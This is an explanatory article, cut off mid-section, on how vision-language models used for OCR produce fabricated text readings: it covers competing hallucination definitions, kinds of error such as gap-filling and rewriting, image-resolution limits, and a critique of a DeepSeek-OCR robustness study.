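# Fabricated text readings by vision-language models in documents, charts and scene text

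## How software reads text in an image

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts text in an image into characters that a computer can store, search and edit. Companies use it to enter invoices and cheques into their books, and libraries use it to make scanned pages searchable. Until recently, OCR software located the print on a page and identified its letters, using little or no information about the language. Since the early 2020s, vision-language models (VLMs), which take in an image and generate text with a language model, have taken over much of this work. They make fewer mistakes on many kinds of page, but they can also return fluent words and exact figures that the image does not support, which traditional OCR rarely does.

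An imaginary receipt shows how traditional programs and VLMs differ when text is illegible. It lists three items at 4.20, 3.75 and 11.30. Below them, the thermal paper has faded, erasing a 2.00 discount and reducing the total of 17.25 to a grey smear. A traditional program would probably skip the smear or return something like "l/.Z5". A VLM may return 19.25, which has two decimals like a real total and equals the sum of the visible prices, but is wrong and was never on the receipt. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report that when the total was missing from images of real receipts, models added up the line items themselves and made errors in doing so.

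### Traditional OCR

The survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts its history of reading machines with the optophone of 1914, which turned printed shapes into tones for a listener to interpret. By the 1950s, dedicated devices compared the shape of each character with stored templates.

Traditional programs in current use, such as Tesseract, docTR and EasyOCR, first locate the text and draw a box around each word or line. A recogniser then turns the pixels inside each box into a string of characters. In CRNN, an influential recogniser from 2015, one neural network extracts visual features along the strip of pixels, another relates each position to its neighbours, and a final step merges the character predictions for all positions into a single string. Some pipelines then check the spelling with a dictionary or a language model. The output normally includes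 the coordinates of each box, which let a clerk find the exact spot on the page, and often a confidence score for each word.

When such a pipeline fails, its output tends to look broken. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) reports that Tesseract and EasyOCR typically split or join words in the wrong place, substitute wrong characters, and scramble the layout of multi-column pages. Errors in one stage also affect later stages. If the detector misses a faint line, the recogniser never receives it, and the line is missing from the output.

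Some traditional errors are hard to spot. If the software reads a "7" as a "1", it can turn one valid price into another, and a dictionary check won't catch it. A spelling check can also change a damaged word into the wrong real word. But the recogniser works from the shapes in the box, so its mistakes usually resemble those shapes.

### Vision-language models

The three main parts of a VLM are a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. *LightOnOCR* (Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin, 2026) describes one example, LightOnOCR-2, which is small by current standards, with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

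In training, their software renders each page at 200 dots per inch and shrinks it so that the longer side is at most 1,540 pixels. A US letter page becomes 1,190 by 1,540 pixels. The vision encoder cuts this image into small square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. To keep the amount of data manageable, the model then merges each two-by-two block of patches into one, leaving a quarter as many vectors. If the patches were 14 pixels wide, a common size, the letter page would give 9,350 vectors before merging and roughly 2,300 after. A small network called the projector converts the merged vectors into the form the language model uses for words.

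The vectors that represent the image are called visual tokens. The language model receives nothing else from the page, so any detail lost in resizing or encoding is unavailable when it generates text. Unlike a recognised letter, a visual token may cover part of a character or parts of several, and the model never has to identify, say, a 7 at a particular place in the image. Li and colleagues point out that plain text or markup from such models generally doesn't link each piece of output to its region of the image.

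The language model then writes the transcription one token at a time. A text token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(next token | image, text so far)

The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The token is usually either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The probability of a whole transcription is the product of the probabilities of the tokens chosen at each step. During training, the model receives a page and the beginning of its correct transcription, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the true next token more probable.

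This procedure does not separate what comes from the image from what comes from the preceding text. Suppose the imaginary receipt has the number 48213 in crisp print. Knowing English does not help predict the 2 after "48", so if the model gets that digit right, it must have come from the image. The words "Thank you for your" appear at the bottom of the receipt, and a coffee stain covers the rest. "Visit", "order" and "purchase" would all fit, and the model will quite likely write one of them. The digit and the guessed word look equally certain in the output. The model's probability for a token does not show whether the token came from the image, because it can be high where the print is clear and also where the phrase is common.

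The token probabilities at each step add up to one, so the model always produces a token, even if that token only ends the text. It leaves a gap or writes "[illegible]" only if training has made that more probable than a guess. Taghadouini and colleagues therefore included blank pages with empty transcriptions in their training data, partly to stop the model from inventing text or looping on empty input.

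A VLM's language prior is its expectation, learned from text, of what is likely to come next. It lets a VLM read a smudged word that a character recogniser cannot, but it can also cause the VLM to misread clear print. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, give the example of a page with the typo "prbolem", which a VLM will often transcribe as "problem". They expect the prior to be strongest in general-purpose VLMs, weaker in those tuned for documents, and practically absent in traditional OCR.

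### Measuring a transcription

Researchers usually score a transcription by counting the edits that would turn it into the correct text. With S substitutions, D deletions and I insertions, and N characters in the correct text, the character error rate is

CER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate (WER) uses the same formula with words in place of characters. If the page has "TOTAL 17.25" and the software returns "TOTAL 19.25", one of the eleven characters and one of the two words are wrong, so CER is about 9% and WER is 50%. The garbled "T0TAL l7.25" has a higher CER (18%) and WER (100%), although a reader could easily correct it.

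Insertions count as errors, so the character error rate can exceed 100%. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, a pipeline built on the VLM MiniCPM-V made more character errors on one type of document than there were characters in the correct text.

Error rates from different studies are seldom comparable, because evaluators clean up the text differently before they count errors. Lee and colleagues convert the page to running text and remove special characters. They also score Chinese by character, since it has no spaces between words. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, keep capitals, accents, punctuation and line breaks, so a mistake in any of them raises the error rate.

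### What people ask the software to do

Reading text in an image covers several tasks, of which transcription allows the least inference. Li and colleagues define transcription as the complete reconstruction of the visible text, notation and structure, with every element of the output verifiable in the image.

Field extraction, unlike transcription, starts with a list of fields, such as seller, date and total, and the user wants a value for each. Choi, Paul and Singh (2026), in *CARLAR Influence*, compare how traditional OCR and VLMs do this with bank cheques, which state the amount once in figures and once in words. Traditional OCR turns both into characters, and developers must then write templates and rules to find the two amounts and compare them. A VLM returns the two fields directly. Some field lists also require inference. The receipt benchmark of Wang and colleagues has 19 fields,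 and a model may have to infer the type "hotel" from room charges, or US dollars from an address in New York. Supplying a currency that isn't printed on the receipt is part of the benchmark's task, but in a transcription it would be an addition to the text.

In document question answering, the answer may not be written on the page, because it may combine several passages or require a calculation. A wrong answer can come from misreading a number or from reasoning badly about a number the model read correctly, and the answer alone does not show which.

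Many of the values in a chart do not appear as text, so the software has to estimate them, for example by judging the height of a bar against an axis. Li and colleagues treat recovering the plotted values as reconstructing the source, and explaining a trend as a further step. Some recent document models recover these values as part of ordinary parsing, including the one that Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) present in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*.

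Scene text is text photographed in the world, on signs, labels and shop fronts. Its lettering, background and lighting are uncontrolled. A sign may also have only a word or two, often a name, which leaves little surrounding text to help identify an unclear letter.

### Why VLMs displaced older pipelines, and what is in use in late 2026

Much of the appeal of VLMs is practical, since a single model can recognise text, analyse layout and answer questions about the result. Taghadouini and colleagues add that traditional pipelines are harder to maintain. To adapt one to a new kind of document, developers often need new annotations for layout, tables and reading order, and must change several components together, whereas a VLM needs examples of pages with the desired output. Developers also turned to VLMs for handwriting and irregular layouts. *The Definitive Guide to OCR in 2026*, a practitioner's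 overview, rates Tesseract as very poor on both, though still hard to beat on cost for clean printed pages.

VLMs also tend to be more accurate on difficult pages, though not by every measure. Li and colleagues report scores for pages that testers had scanned, bent, tilted or photographed from a screen. PP-StructureV3, a toolkit of separate modules, fell from 84.68 out of 100 on scans to 37.98 on tilted pages, while every listed system that generates its text stayed above 85 in all conditions. Gardella and colleagues tested 17 systems on 175 pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship, digitised from noisy microfilm. The VLM Qwen 3.6, in its reasoning mode, had a median CER of 1.72%, against 5.74% for docTR and 11.86% for Tesseract. It was far better on most pages, but it failed so badly on a few that its average CER was 11.17%, against 10.23% for docTR.

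In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, the best pipeline built on a general vision model, which passed pages in chunks to Qwen3-VL, did far worse than conventional OCR. Marker, a parser trained specifically for documents, did best.

Traditional programs are therefore still in use, and some systems now combine the two approaches. *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026) describes the simplest hybrid, in which developers keep the old detection model and replace the various recognisers with one model that has a language-model decoder. The groups below follow the survey by Li and colleagues.

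| Kind of system | How it produces text | Examples | Size in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional toolkits | Separate modules detect and recognise text | PP-OCRv6, Tesseract, docTR | 1.5 to 34.5 million (PP-OCRv6) |
| OCR-specialised VLMs | One model writes out the whole page | OvisOCR2, HunyuanOCR-1.5, DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 0.8 to 4 billion (2026 releases) |
| Hybrid workflows | A layout stage divides the page and a VLM reads each region | TeleOCR, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, MinerU2.5-Pro | 0.6 to 3 billion |
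| General-purpose VLMs | The user asks for a transcription in a prompt | GPT-6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.8 | Mostly undisclosed |
| Commercial services | Varies, and often undisclosed | Mistral OCR 4, Google Document AI, Amazon Textract | Undisclosed |

New versions appear every few months. One of them, PaddlePaddle's *PaddleOCR-VL-1.8*, has 1.0 billion parameters and handles text, tables, formulas, charts and seals.

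On OmniDocBench v1.6, a widely used test of full-page transcription, the eight specialised and hybrid systems that Li and colleagues selected in October 2026 scored between 93.26 and 96.91 out of 100. General-purpose VLMs on the official leaderboard scored between 83.76 and 93.70. The two best results came from different designs, the hybrid TeleOCR and the whole-page model OvisOCR2. Every selected system above 95 had at most 1.2 billion parameters, so training on documents seems to matter more than size for this kind of page. The scores combine text, tables and formulas, and the selected systems differ by at most 1.75 points on text but by up to 8.78 on tables.

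## When a reading counts as fabricated

Character and word error rates don't distinguish misread letters from invented ones, so researchers who wanted to study invented text separately had to define it, and their definitions differ. Most use the word "hallucination", which in research on language models means false or misleading output presented as fact. Gardella and colleagues note that its meaning is less clear in OCR.

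### The published definitions

Gardella and colleagues call an error a hallucination if the text is linguistically plausible but either contradicts the image or has no direct visual evidence in it. An example is a word that fits the sentence but appears nowhere on the page. Misreading an "e" as a "c" in degraded print is still an ordinary recognition error.

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) start from damaged documents in *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*. They define "perceptual hallucination" as a VLM generating information as if it had perceived it when the visual evidence is absent or damaged. As worded, this definition includes information that happens to be correct. It excludes cases where a model changes clearly legible text.

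In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, a study of scene text, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) use "semantic hallucination" to mean answers that make sense but do not match the image. Models tend to give such answers when the lettering is ambiguous or spells no real word. The term also covers misreadings of clear text. In one demonstration, the researchers edited "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa" in photographs, and models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL".

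Lee and colleagues distinguish two failures that can share a single label. A model may fill in text it cannot see, or it may replace text it can see because that text is improbable. In an earlier version of their paper, they called these silent corrections "text correction hallucinations".

General research on VLMs uses the same labels differently. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "perceptual" for claims about visual content that is not in the image and "semantic" for misinterpretations of content that is. Under that scheme the "MOTEL" answer is arguably perceptual, whereas Liu and colleagues call it semantic. *HalluScope* (2026) adopts a list of twelve hallucination types, one of which, "OCR", covers any failure to read visible text, numbers or symbols correctly, and so would include even the "c" for an "e".

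The definitions, taken at their word, classify the same four outputs differently:

| Definition | "c" for "e" in degraded print | Hidden letters guessed correctly | Clear typo corrected | Extra name in a clear list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardella and colleagues | No | No, since it is not an error | Yes | Yes |
| Hwang and colleagues | Possibly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Only if the result makes sense | No | Yes | Probably |
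| *HalluScope* ("OCR" type) | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |

A hallucination rate therefore means little without the definition behind it. "Fabricated reading" is broader than most of these definitions. It covers any text that a model presents as read from an image but that the image does not support, whether the print is missing or clear and whether the text turns out right or wrong. It also drops the requirement that the text be plausible. That requirement excludes few numbers, since almost any digit can plausibly follow another.

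### Kinds of error

The imaginary receipt with the faded total can illustrate the main kinds of error. If the software returns a printed 11.30 as 11.80, it has probably confused a 3 with an 8, which is a recognition error. Returning 19.25 for the total, which has faded to a grey smear, is gap-filling. Changing the clearly printed misspelling "CAPUCCINO" to "CAPPUCCINO" is rewriting, which replaces legible but unlikely text with something more familiar. A fourth item in the output that matches no line on the receipt is a spurious addition, and leaving out the third item is an omission.

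Gap-filling, rewriting and spurious additions produce fabricated readings. Recognition errors do not, because the wrong character came from a shape in the image. Omissions can badly mislead a reader, but they don't count as fabrications because they add no unsupported text.

When a model transcribing a receipt gets stuck in a repetition loop, it writes the same price over and over until it reaches its length limit. The extra text is unsupported, but the error is obvious, and software can detect it too. In *Reading or Guessing?*, a study of OCR on Ancient Greek and Arabic editions, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) searched for five or more identical tokens in a row. An item repeated only once is more dangerous because a reader could believe the customer bought two.

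Some outputs are borderline. Gardella and colleagues use "spurious additions" both for extra names in a legible list and for words that models produce over patches with no recoverable text. The second case is better treated as gap-filling, because the model could have marked the patch as illegible. When a model inserts an extra name between two legible ones, there is no illegible text to mark. They also describe "semantic substitutions", in which a model replaces one person or country with another. When the original is legible, this is close to rewriting, although the printed name may be at least as ordinary as its replacement.

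Lee and colleagues found another borderline case, which they call context leakage. When they asked a model to read a highlighted word they had altered, it sometimes returned a different prominent word from the same page. That word was in the image, but not where the model was supposed to read. This also counts as a fabricated reading, because a transcription gives the location of words as well as the words themselves.

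Researchers sort errors by comparing strings. Karamolegkou and colleagues class a wrong Greek word as a character confusion if it is within two letter edits of the correct word, and as a word substitution otherwise. Lee and colleagues alter words before rendering them as a page, and count an output as rewritten only if it matches the original word.

In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) generated 781 scenes with a misspelt word on a sign, label or similar surface, in surroundings that suggest the correct spelling. They class an output as "literal" if it matches the misspelling, "canonical" if it matches the conventional word, and "other" if it matches neither. They call canonical outputs rewriting, but warn that the name describes only the result and does not imply that the model recognised the misspelling and then corrected it.

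### Hard cases

When a model reads a handwritten 7 with a stroke through it as a 1, the natural explanation is a recognition error, because the shapes are similar. But if the 1 makes the total agree with the items above it, the model's expectations may have helped to produce it. The same difficulty arises with letters. When Cheng and colleagues swapped a lowercase "l" and "i" in images, as in "ieopard", the models returned the conventional word 59.78% of the time, compared with 37.17% for other swaps based on letter shape. They note that this fits both misreading and correction, since the two letters look alike and the result is a real word.

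A model that corrects a clear typo when transcribing a page is rewriting the text, even if the result is better English. Someone checking whether a contract contains the error would get the wrong answer.

*A model returns "St." as "Street".* The expansion may well be right, but the letters "reet" are not on the page, and in another address "St." could mean "Saint". In a transcription, this is a form of rewriting, even though an abbreviation is a plausible thing to find in print. Instructions can settle whether the expansion is acceptable. Gardella and colleagues told their models not to correct or expand abbreviations, but a user who wants full postal addresses may ask for them to be expanded.

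When a model reads a list of eleven names and returns twelve, the extra name is a spurious addition. The other names make it plausible, but they are not evidence that the list contained it.

If the order number box on a form is empty and the software returns a number, that is gap-filling, even though no text was ever lost. Field extraction sometimes allows inference, such as inferring US dollars from a New York address, but an empty box gives no basis for inferring an order number. *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* tests a similar case in document question answering. It replaces a name or other entity in an existing question with one of the same type from elsewhere in the document, so that the question looks reasonable but has no answer, and tests whether models detect this.

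### Why a correct guess still counts

The most disputed case is a guess that turns out to be right. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the word "Beautiful" in a damaged image. Six letters are clear, the "e" is partly hidden, and the "t" and "i" are hidden. Under the paper's training rule, the model should copy the clear letters, include the "e" but flag it as partly hidden, and leave a space for the "t" and "i". If the model writes "ti", it breaks the rule even though the letters are correct.

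That may seem pedantic, since no other common English word fits. The argument for the rule has three steps:

1. A transcription asserts what the page shows.
2. The model would have supplied the same letters if the hidden ones had been different.
3. So, for those letters, the output does not report the page, even when it happens to be right.

The second step needs no experiment when the letters are completely covered. Suppose the sign painter had mistakenly written "Beauitful", and a sticker now hides the "it". A photograph of that sign would be identical to one of the correctly spelt sign with the same sticker, so any program that always gives the same output for the same image must return the same word for both.

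The argument is weaker for partly hidden letters. If the top of the "t" is visible, a different letter would have left a different mark, and the output might have changed. Such a letter is partly read and partly inferred, which is why He and colleagues have the model include it but flag it.

Scoring only wrong guesses as fabricated would also reward luck. A model that fills in a hidden digit of an account number at random will be right about one time in ten, but it hasn't read the digit even then, so the correct guesses should count as fabricated too.

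#### How editors mark restored text

Scholars who publish damaged inscriptions and papyri face the same problem, and they mark the letters they supplied. They follow the Leiden conventions, a system of signs that classical scholars agreed on in Leiden in 1931. Square brackets enclose lost letters that the editor has restored. In *Editorial restoration*, part of the EpiDoc guidelines for encoding ancient texts, Tupman and Bodard (2026) give the example "[In]comparabilis", a Latin word whose first two letters are lost. They explain that the editor may restore such letters from other texts or from contextual knowledge. A question mark inside the brackets can show that the restoration is uncertain.

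Other signs cover several of the hard cases above. A dot under a letter means that the letter would be ambiguous without its context. Round brackets enclose the letters an editor adds to expand an abbreviation, as in "St(reet)". EpiDoc also lists signs for gaps that nobody can restore, which give the exact or approximate number of missing characters or show that the number is unknown.

In this system the damaged word becomes "Bẹau[ti]ful". The editor uses the same knowledge of English as the model and supplies the same letters, but marks the "ti" as restored and the "e" as doubtful. Because the editor doesn't claim to see the bracketed letters, the restoration is not a fabricated reading. He and colleagues are stricter than the Leiden conventions, since they want a blank even where an editor could restore the letters confidently.

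#### Objections

This argument allows context to help identify marks that are on the page. Cheng and colleagues similarly recommend using context mainly where the visual evidence is uncertain. One objection is that people also use context when they read. Lee and colleagues compare rewriting by VLMs to the way people understand words with scrambled letters, and people easily miss typos in their own writing. But a person who copies "prbolem" as "problem" has also made a false copy, and editors check transcriptions against the original for that reason.

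Another objection is that users often want the corrected text. A library may prefer modern spelling in its search index, and someone who photographs a restaurant sign probably doesn't care whether the painter misspelt "Beautiful". Correcting text is a legitimate task, and the result is a fabricated reading only if the software presents it as what is written on the page. Still, it is safer to transcribe first and correct afterwards, because nobody can recover the original spelling from a silently corrected text.

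This reply is weaker when the request is vague. "Read this sign" could mean "copy the letters" or "tell me what it says", and "Beautiful" is a good answer to the second request. The correct-guess argument therefore applies to transcription and to any output that people use as evidence of what a page contains. It does not show that every correct guess does harm.

### Changing the pixels

When the text is legible, nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether the output depends on it. The practical test is to change the text in the image, run the model again and check whether the output changes to match. The "MMOTEL" edit is a simple version of this test. Lee and colleagues apply it to whole pages by altering about 5% of the characters, rendering the page clearly and using the altered text as the correct answer, so a model that restores the original words scores lower.

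Researchers can also remove the text. Hwang and colleagues built 2,671 pairs of original and damaged images. If the damage has removed every trace of a value and the model still gives the same value for both images, it cannot have read the second answer from that spot. The answer may come from the model's language prior or from other text on the page, such as the other prices on a receipt.

Cheng and colleagues placed the same patch of lettering, pixel for pixel, in two scenes, one that suggested the conventional word and one that encouraged exact copying. The models rewrote the text somewhat more often in the first scene, so the surroundings must have contributed to the rewriting.

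The new text has to be legible, because otherwise a failure to read it could be mistaken for rewriting. Cheng and colleagues therefore accepted an image only after checking that the misspelling was readable in a crop that excluded the scene. Even legible strings may be harder to recognise when they are unfamiliar. Karamolegkou and colleagues altered the characters of Greek and Arabic text and found that VLMs made many more errors, but they caution that this could reflect difficulty with unfamiliar letter sequences as well as a bias towards real words. An output that restores the original word is therefore much stronger evidence of rewriting than one that contains some other error.

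Passing the test is also a matter of degree. A model that reads "prbolem" as "problem" will also return "problem" for the correctly spelt word, so swapping those two letters would not change its output. The correct reading is still not a fabrication, because the output would have changed if the page had said "program". The pixels determined the word, though not every letter of it. By contrast, changing letters hidden under a sticker could not affect the output at all.

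A fluent error, such as a wrong but real word, does not prove that the model ignored the image. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to each token with and without the Greek page. Wrong words depended less on the image than confusions between similar letters did in olmOCR-2-7B, an OCR-specialised VLM, but more in the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. The comparison requires access to the model's internal probabilities and was possible for only three of the five VLMs in the study.

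All these tests require the image and the chance to run the model again. Suppose a second receipt has no discount, and its items add up to the printed total of 19.25. If the model transcribes the total as 19.25, someone who has only the transcription cannot tell whether the model read the figure or calculated it. To find out, they would need to change the printed total in the image to, say, 19.75 and run the model again.

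## How image size and language expectations turn reading into guessing

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing new evidence against prior expectations, gives an idealised account of how to choose between possible readings of a page:

p(text | image) ∝ p(image | text) × p(text)

The term on the left is the probability of a particular reading, given the image, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The visual evidence, p(image | text), is how probable this image would be if the page had that text. The last term, p(text), is the language prior, or how probable the text was before anyone looked at the page. A plausible reading that fits the image poorly can therefore be more probable than an implausible one, unless the implausible one fits very well.

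### The odds on a typo

Dividing the formula for one reading by the formula for another gives the odds between them. For the typo "prbolem" against the real word "problem":

odds of "prbolem" = [p(image | "prbolem") / p(image | "problem")] × [p("prbolem") / p("problem")]

Suppose the print is small and smeared, so the pixels favour the typo by only 20 to 1, while the prior favours the real word by 1,000 to 1. (These numbers are invented.) The odds of the typo are 20 × 1/1,000 = 0.02, so an ideal reader returns "problem" despite the pixel evidence. If a sharper image favours the typo by 1,000,000 to 1, its odds are 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000, and the ideal reader returns the typo.

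In the smeared case, guessing "problem" is correct about 50 times out of 51. But the errors all fall on pages where somebody wrote something unusual, such as a rare surname or a part number.

If a sticker covers the letters completely, the odds depend only on the prior. For digits, the prior is often nearly even. With an even prior, if the pixels of a smeared digit favour a 3 over an 8 by 2 to 1, a reader who writes 3 will be wrong a third of the time. Other text on the page can make one digit more likely than another, as the item prices did on the imaginary receipt.

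A VLM does not literally compute this product, since it has no separate visual and language scores to multiply. Instead, it learns how much to rely on the image and how much on the preceding text, in a balance that suits its training pages. If nearly all the transcriptions of those pages are correctly spelt, the model gets little practice in copying unusual strings. Some transcriptions also come from other VLMs. Taghadouini and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B to transcribe much of the training data for LightOnOCR-2, so wherever Qwen silently corrected a typo, the data trained LightOnOCR-2 to do the same.

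A real model can therefore depart from the ideal in either direction, by overriding clear print or by transcribing smudged text too literally. The formula is still useful because it predicts that language expectations should matter more as the image gets worse.

### How many pixels a letter gets

Image size matters because most VLMs shrink large pages before encoding them. An A4 page is 842 points tall (a point is 1/72 of an inch), so the height of the type in the resized image is

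type height in pixels = type size in points × page height in pixels / 842

Lee and colleagues set their test pages in 9-point type, a common size for footnotes and contract terms. This type is about 16 pixels high on an A4 page scaled to 1,540 pixels tall, and about 8 pixels high when the page is scaled to 768. Lower-case letters such as "e" and "c" are roughly half that height, or about 8 pixels in the larger image and 4 in the smaller one. At 4 pixels, the bar that distinguishes an "e" from a "c" is a fraction of a pixel thick and may appear only as a slightly darker grey.

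Image size limits differ widely between models. The first version of LightOnOCR limited the longest side to 1,024 pixels, and its developers raised this to 1,540 for LightOnOCR-2, partly to make small text more legible. An A4 page rendered at 200 dots per inch is about 2,340 pixels tall, so even the newer model receives fewer than half of the page's pixels. A person who checks the result against the original file sees a much sharper page than the model received.

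The encoder then compresses the image further. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes a VLM that DeepSeek designed to do OCR with very few visual tokens. Its encoder cuts the image into patches 16 pixels wide and then reduces their number by a factor of 16, which leaves one visual token for every 64-by-64-pixel area. The model's two smallest resolution modes, Tiny and Small, squash the page into a square, while Base and Large keep the page's proportions and pad the sides.

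The table shows this calculation for an A4 page of 9-point type with ordinary line spacing. The token count for LightOnOCR-2 is based on an assumed patch width of 14 pixels.

| Model and mode | Page height in pixels | Visual tokens | Height of 9-point type in pixels | Lines of text per visual token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny | 512 | 64 | 5.5 | about 10 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Small | 640 | 100 | 6.8 | about 8 |
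| DeepSeek-OCR, Base | 1,024 | 256, including padding | 10.9 | about 5 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Large | 1,280 | 400, including padding | 13.7 | about 4 |
| LightOnOCR-2 | 1,540 | about 2,100 | 16.5 | about 1.4 |

Other systems fall between these settings or well above them. The document parser in *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) accepts at most 1,280 visual tokens of 28 by 28 pixels, so an A4 page can be at most about 1,190 pixels tall. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2026) gives 1,120 visual tokens as the maximum for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and lists several open models that use more than 6,000 for a page.

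DeepSeek's own tests show how much these limits matter on dense pages. Wei and colleagues measured edit distance, which is 0 for a perfect transcription and close to 1 when almost nothing matches. On newspapers, DeepSeek-OCR scored 0.94 in Tiny mode, 0.645 in Base and 0.122 in a mode that adds enlarged tiles of the page. On slides, which have little text, even Tiny scored 0.116.

### The DeepSeek-OCR study

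DeepSeek built the model to test whether a picture of a text could replace the text as input to a language model while using fewer tokens. Wei and colleagues reported about 97% precision when a page had fewer than ten text tokens for every visual token, and about 60% when it had nearly twenty. They suggested that the decline beyond ten might come from more complex layouts or from text blurring at 512 or 640 pixels.

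In January 2026, Liang, Ying and colleagues asked in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* how much of that precision came from the image. They took the text of 112 English pages from Fox, the benchmark DeepSeek had used, and rendered it as new images. The pages ranged from 600 to 2,500 text tokens. They then made the text progressively less predictable and ran DeepSeek-OCR on it in Tiny, Small and Base modes.

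In one version they replaced important words and phrases with absurd ones. For example, "has already been published in other issues of the Speaker" became "has already been breadboxed in other whispers of the Squeaker". In other versions they swapped two letters in some words, or shuffled all the letters in those words. Finally, they replaced the whole text with random strings of two to ten letters in mixed upper and lower case.

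| Text on the page | Precision in Tiny (%) | Precision in Small (%) | Precision in Base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Absurd word substitutions | 76.8 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1 | 88.1 | 93.8 |
| All letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7 | 86.6 | 94.0 |
| Random strings | 19.8 | 42.1 | 61.7 |

The abstract reports that precision fell "from approximately 90% to 20%" without linguistic support, but those figures apply only to Tiny mode. In Base mode, precision fell much less, from 97.9% to 61.7%.

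In some errors, the model clearly rewrote the text. It turned "ayreadl" into "already" and the shuffled word "eepetadr" (from "repeated") into "expected". It also read "Squeaker" as "Square".

Liang and colleagues also ran the normal and random pages through eleven other systems. Most of the VLMs lost between 37 and 60 percentage points of accuracy on the random text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large general-purpose model, fell from 98.7% to 56.8%, and HunyuanOCR, a small specialised one, fell from 97.8% to 38.0%. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional pipeline, fell only 4.9 points, from 94.4% to 89.5%. It was less accurate than most of the VLMs on normal text but far more accurate than all of them on random text.

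The study also tested how much text the model could read from one image, using stories written by GPT-5.1 and rendered at increasing lengths. Precision fell to zero at about 8,500 text tokens in most modes and 10,500 in Small. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of the visual tokens. But Wei and colleagues trained the model on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, so it may have been unable to write out anything longer. That would also explain why Tiny and Large, with 64 and 400 visual tokens, failed at the same length.

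Failures on shorter pages are harder to explain that way. In an example from Base mode, the model transcribed the opening of a 2,500-token story with only small errors, such as a wrong street name. The image size was fixed, so longer text meant smaller letters, and the model produced fluent sentences that had almost nothing to do with the page. At 3,000 tokens, the same opening, about a phonograph in a bookshop, became "The growth of the Internet has run like a sawmilling machine." At 4,000 tokens, the model repeated a phrase about a narrow hallway.

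### Does a lower score on random text mean guessing?

The results on random strings don't establish Liang and colleagues' conclusion that most of the model's accuracy in the compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition".

If Tiny mode scores 88% on normal text and 20% on random text, the 68-point difference doesn't measure how much the model guessed. In Bayes' rule the visual evidence and the prior multiply, so a correct reading can't be divided between them by subtraction. Suppose the pixels narrow a letter down to "h" or "b", and the rest of the word, "_ouse", settles it. Unlike a model guessing without looking, this one needs both the pixels and the prior to read "house" correctly, and it could get the word wrong if either were removed.

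Random strings are also unlike almost anything in the training data, so a model may recognise them badly even when the image is clear. *MonkeyOCRv2* gives a similar warning about tests with scrambled characters.

Tokenization also makes random strings harder for vision-language models to read. A common word such as "problem" is often a single token, but a random string usually splits into several, and each token is another chance for error. If a model got 95% of tokens right regardless of the text, it would get 95% of one-token words right but only about 81% of four-token strings (0.95⁴). PaddleOCR-v5 predicts individual characters, so random strings don't put it at the same disadvantage.

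Mixed case makes the strings even harder to read. Letters such as C, K, V and Z have nearly the same shape in upper and lower case. In ordinary English, a letter's position usually shows which case to expect, but in "pWxZCks" a model can judge the case of such letters only by their size.

DeepSeek-OCR's output looks more like bad reading than guessing. It transcribed "qUtjpy pWxZCks" as "u'qtippy piwZckus", which keeps most of the letters and adds a few that make the strings easier to pronounce. A model that ignored the image could not have produced this. The changes move the strings slightly towards familiar letter patterns, and each altered string counts as an error.

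The comparison between systems also has weaknesses. The study's claim that pipelines resist these changes better than end-to-end models rests on PaddleOCR-v5 alone. The other pipeline, MinerU, scored 3.7% on random text but only 8.9% on normal text, because its layout detector treated the whole page as one box, so its failure on random text isn't evidence of reliance on language. MonkeyOCR did best among the systems the study calls end-to-end, with its 3-billion-parameter version keeping 80.0% precision on random text, but Wei and colleagues had classed it as a pipeline. Counting it as one would strengthen the case for pipelines, but it also shows how much the comparison depends on how systems are classified.

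Other tests support the contrast. Karamolegkou and colleagues altered characters in Greek and Arabic text, which raised the character error rate of the traditional programs Tesseract and Kraken by at most 6.1 percentage points, but raised DeepSeek-OCR's by 12.6 points in Greek and 23.6 in Arabic. Shuffling the word order, which leaves each word intact, raised no model's error rate by more than 1.7 points. The spelling of a word seems to matter much more than the words around it, at least on clear print.

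### What happens when the image shrinks

A better test is to keep the text the same and change the amount of visual detail. If unfamiliar text were the whole problem, it should cause errors in sharp images as well as small ones. Unfamiliar text should cause more errors as the image shrinks if the model uses language expectations to fill in missing detail.

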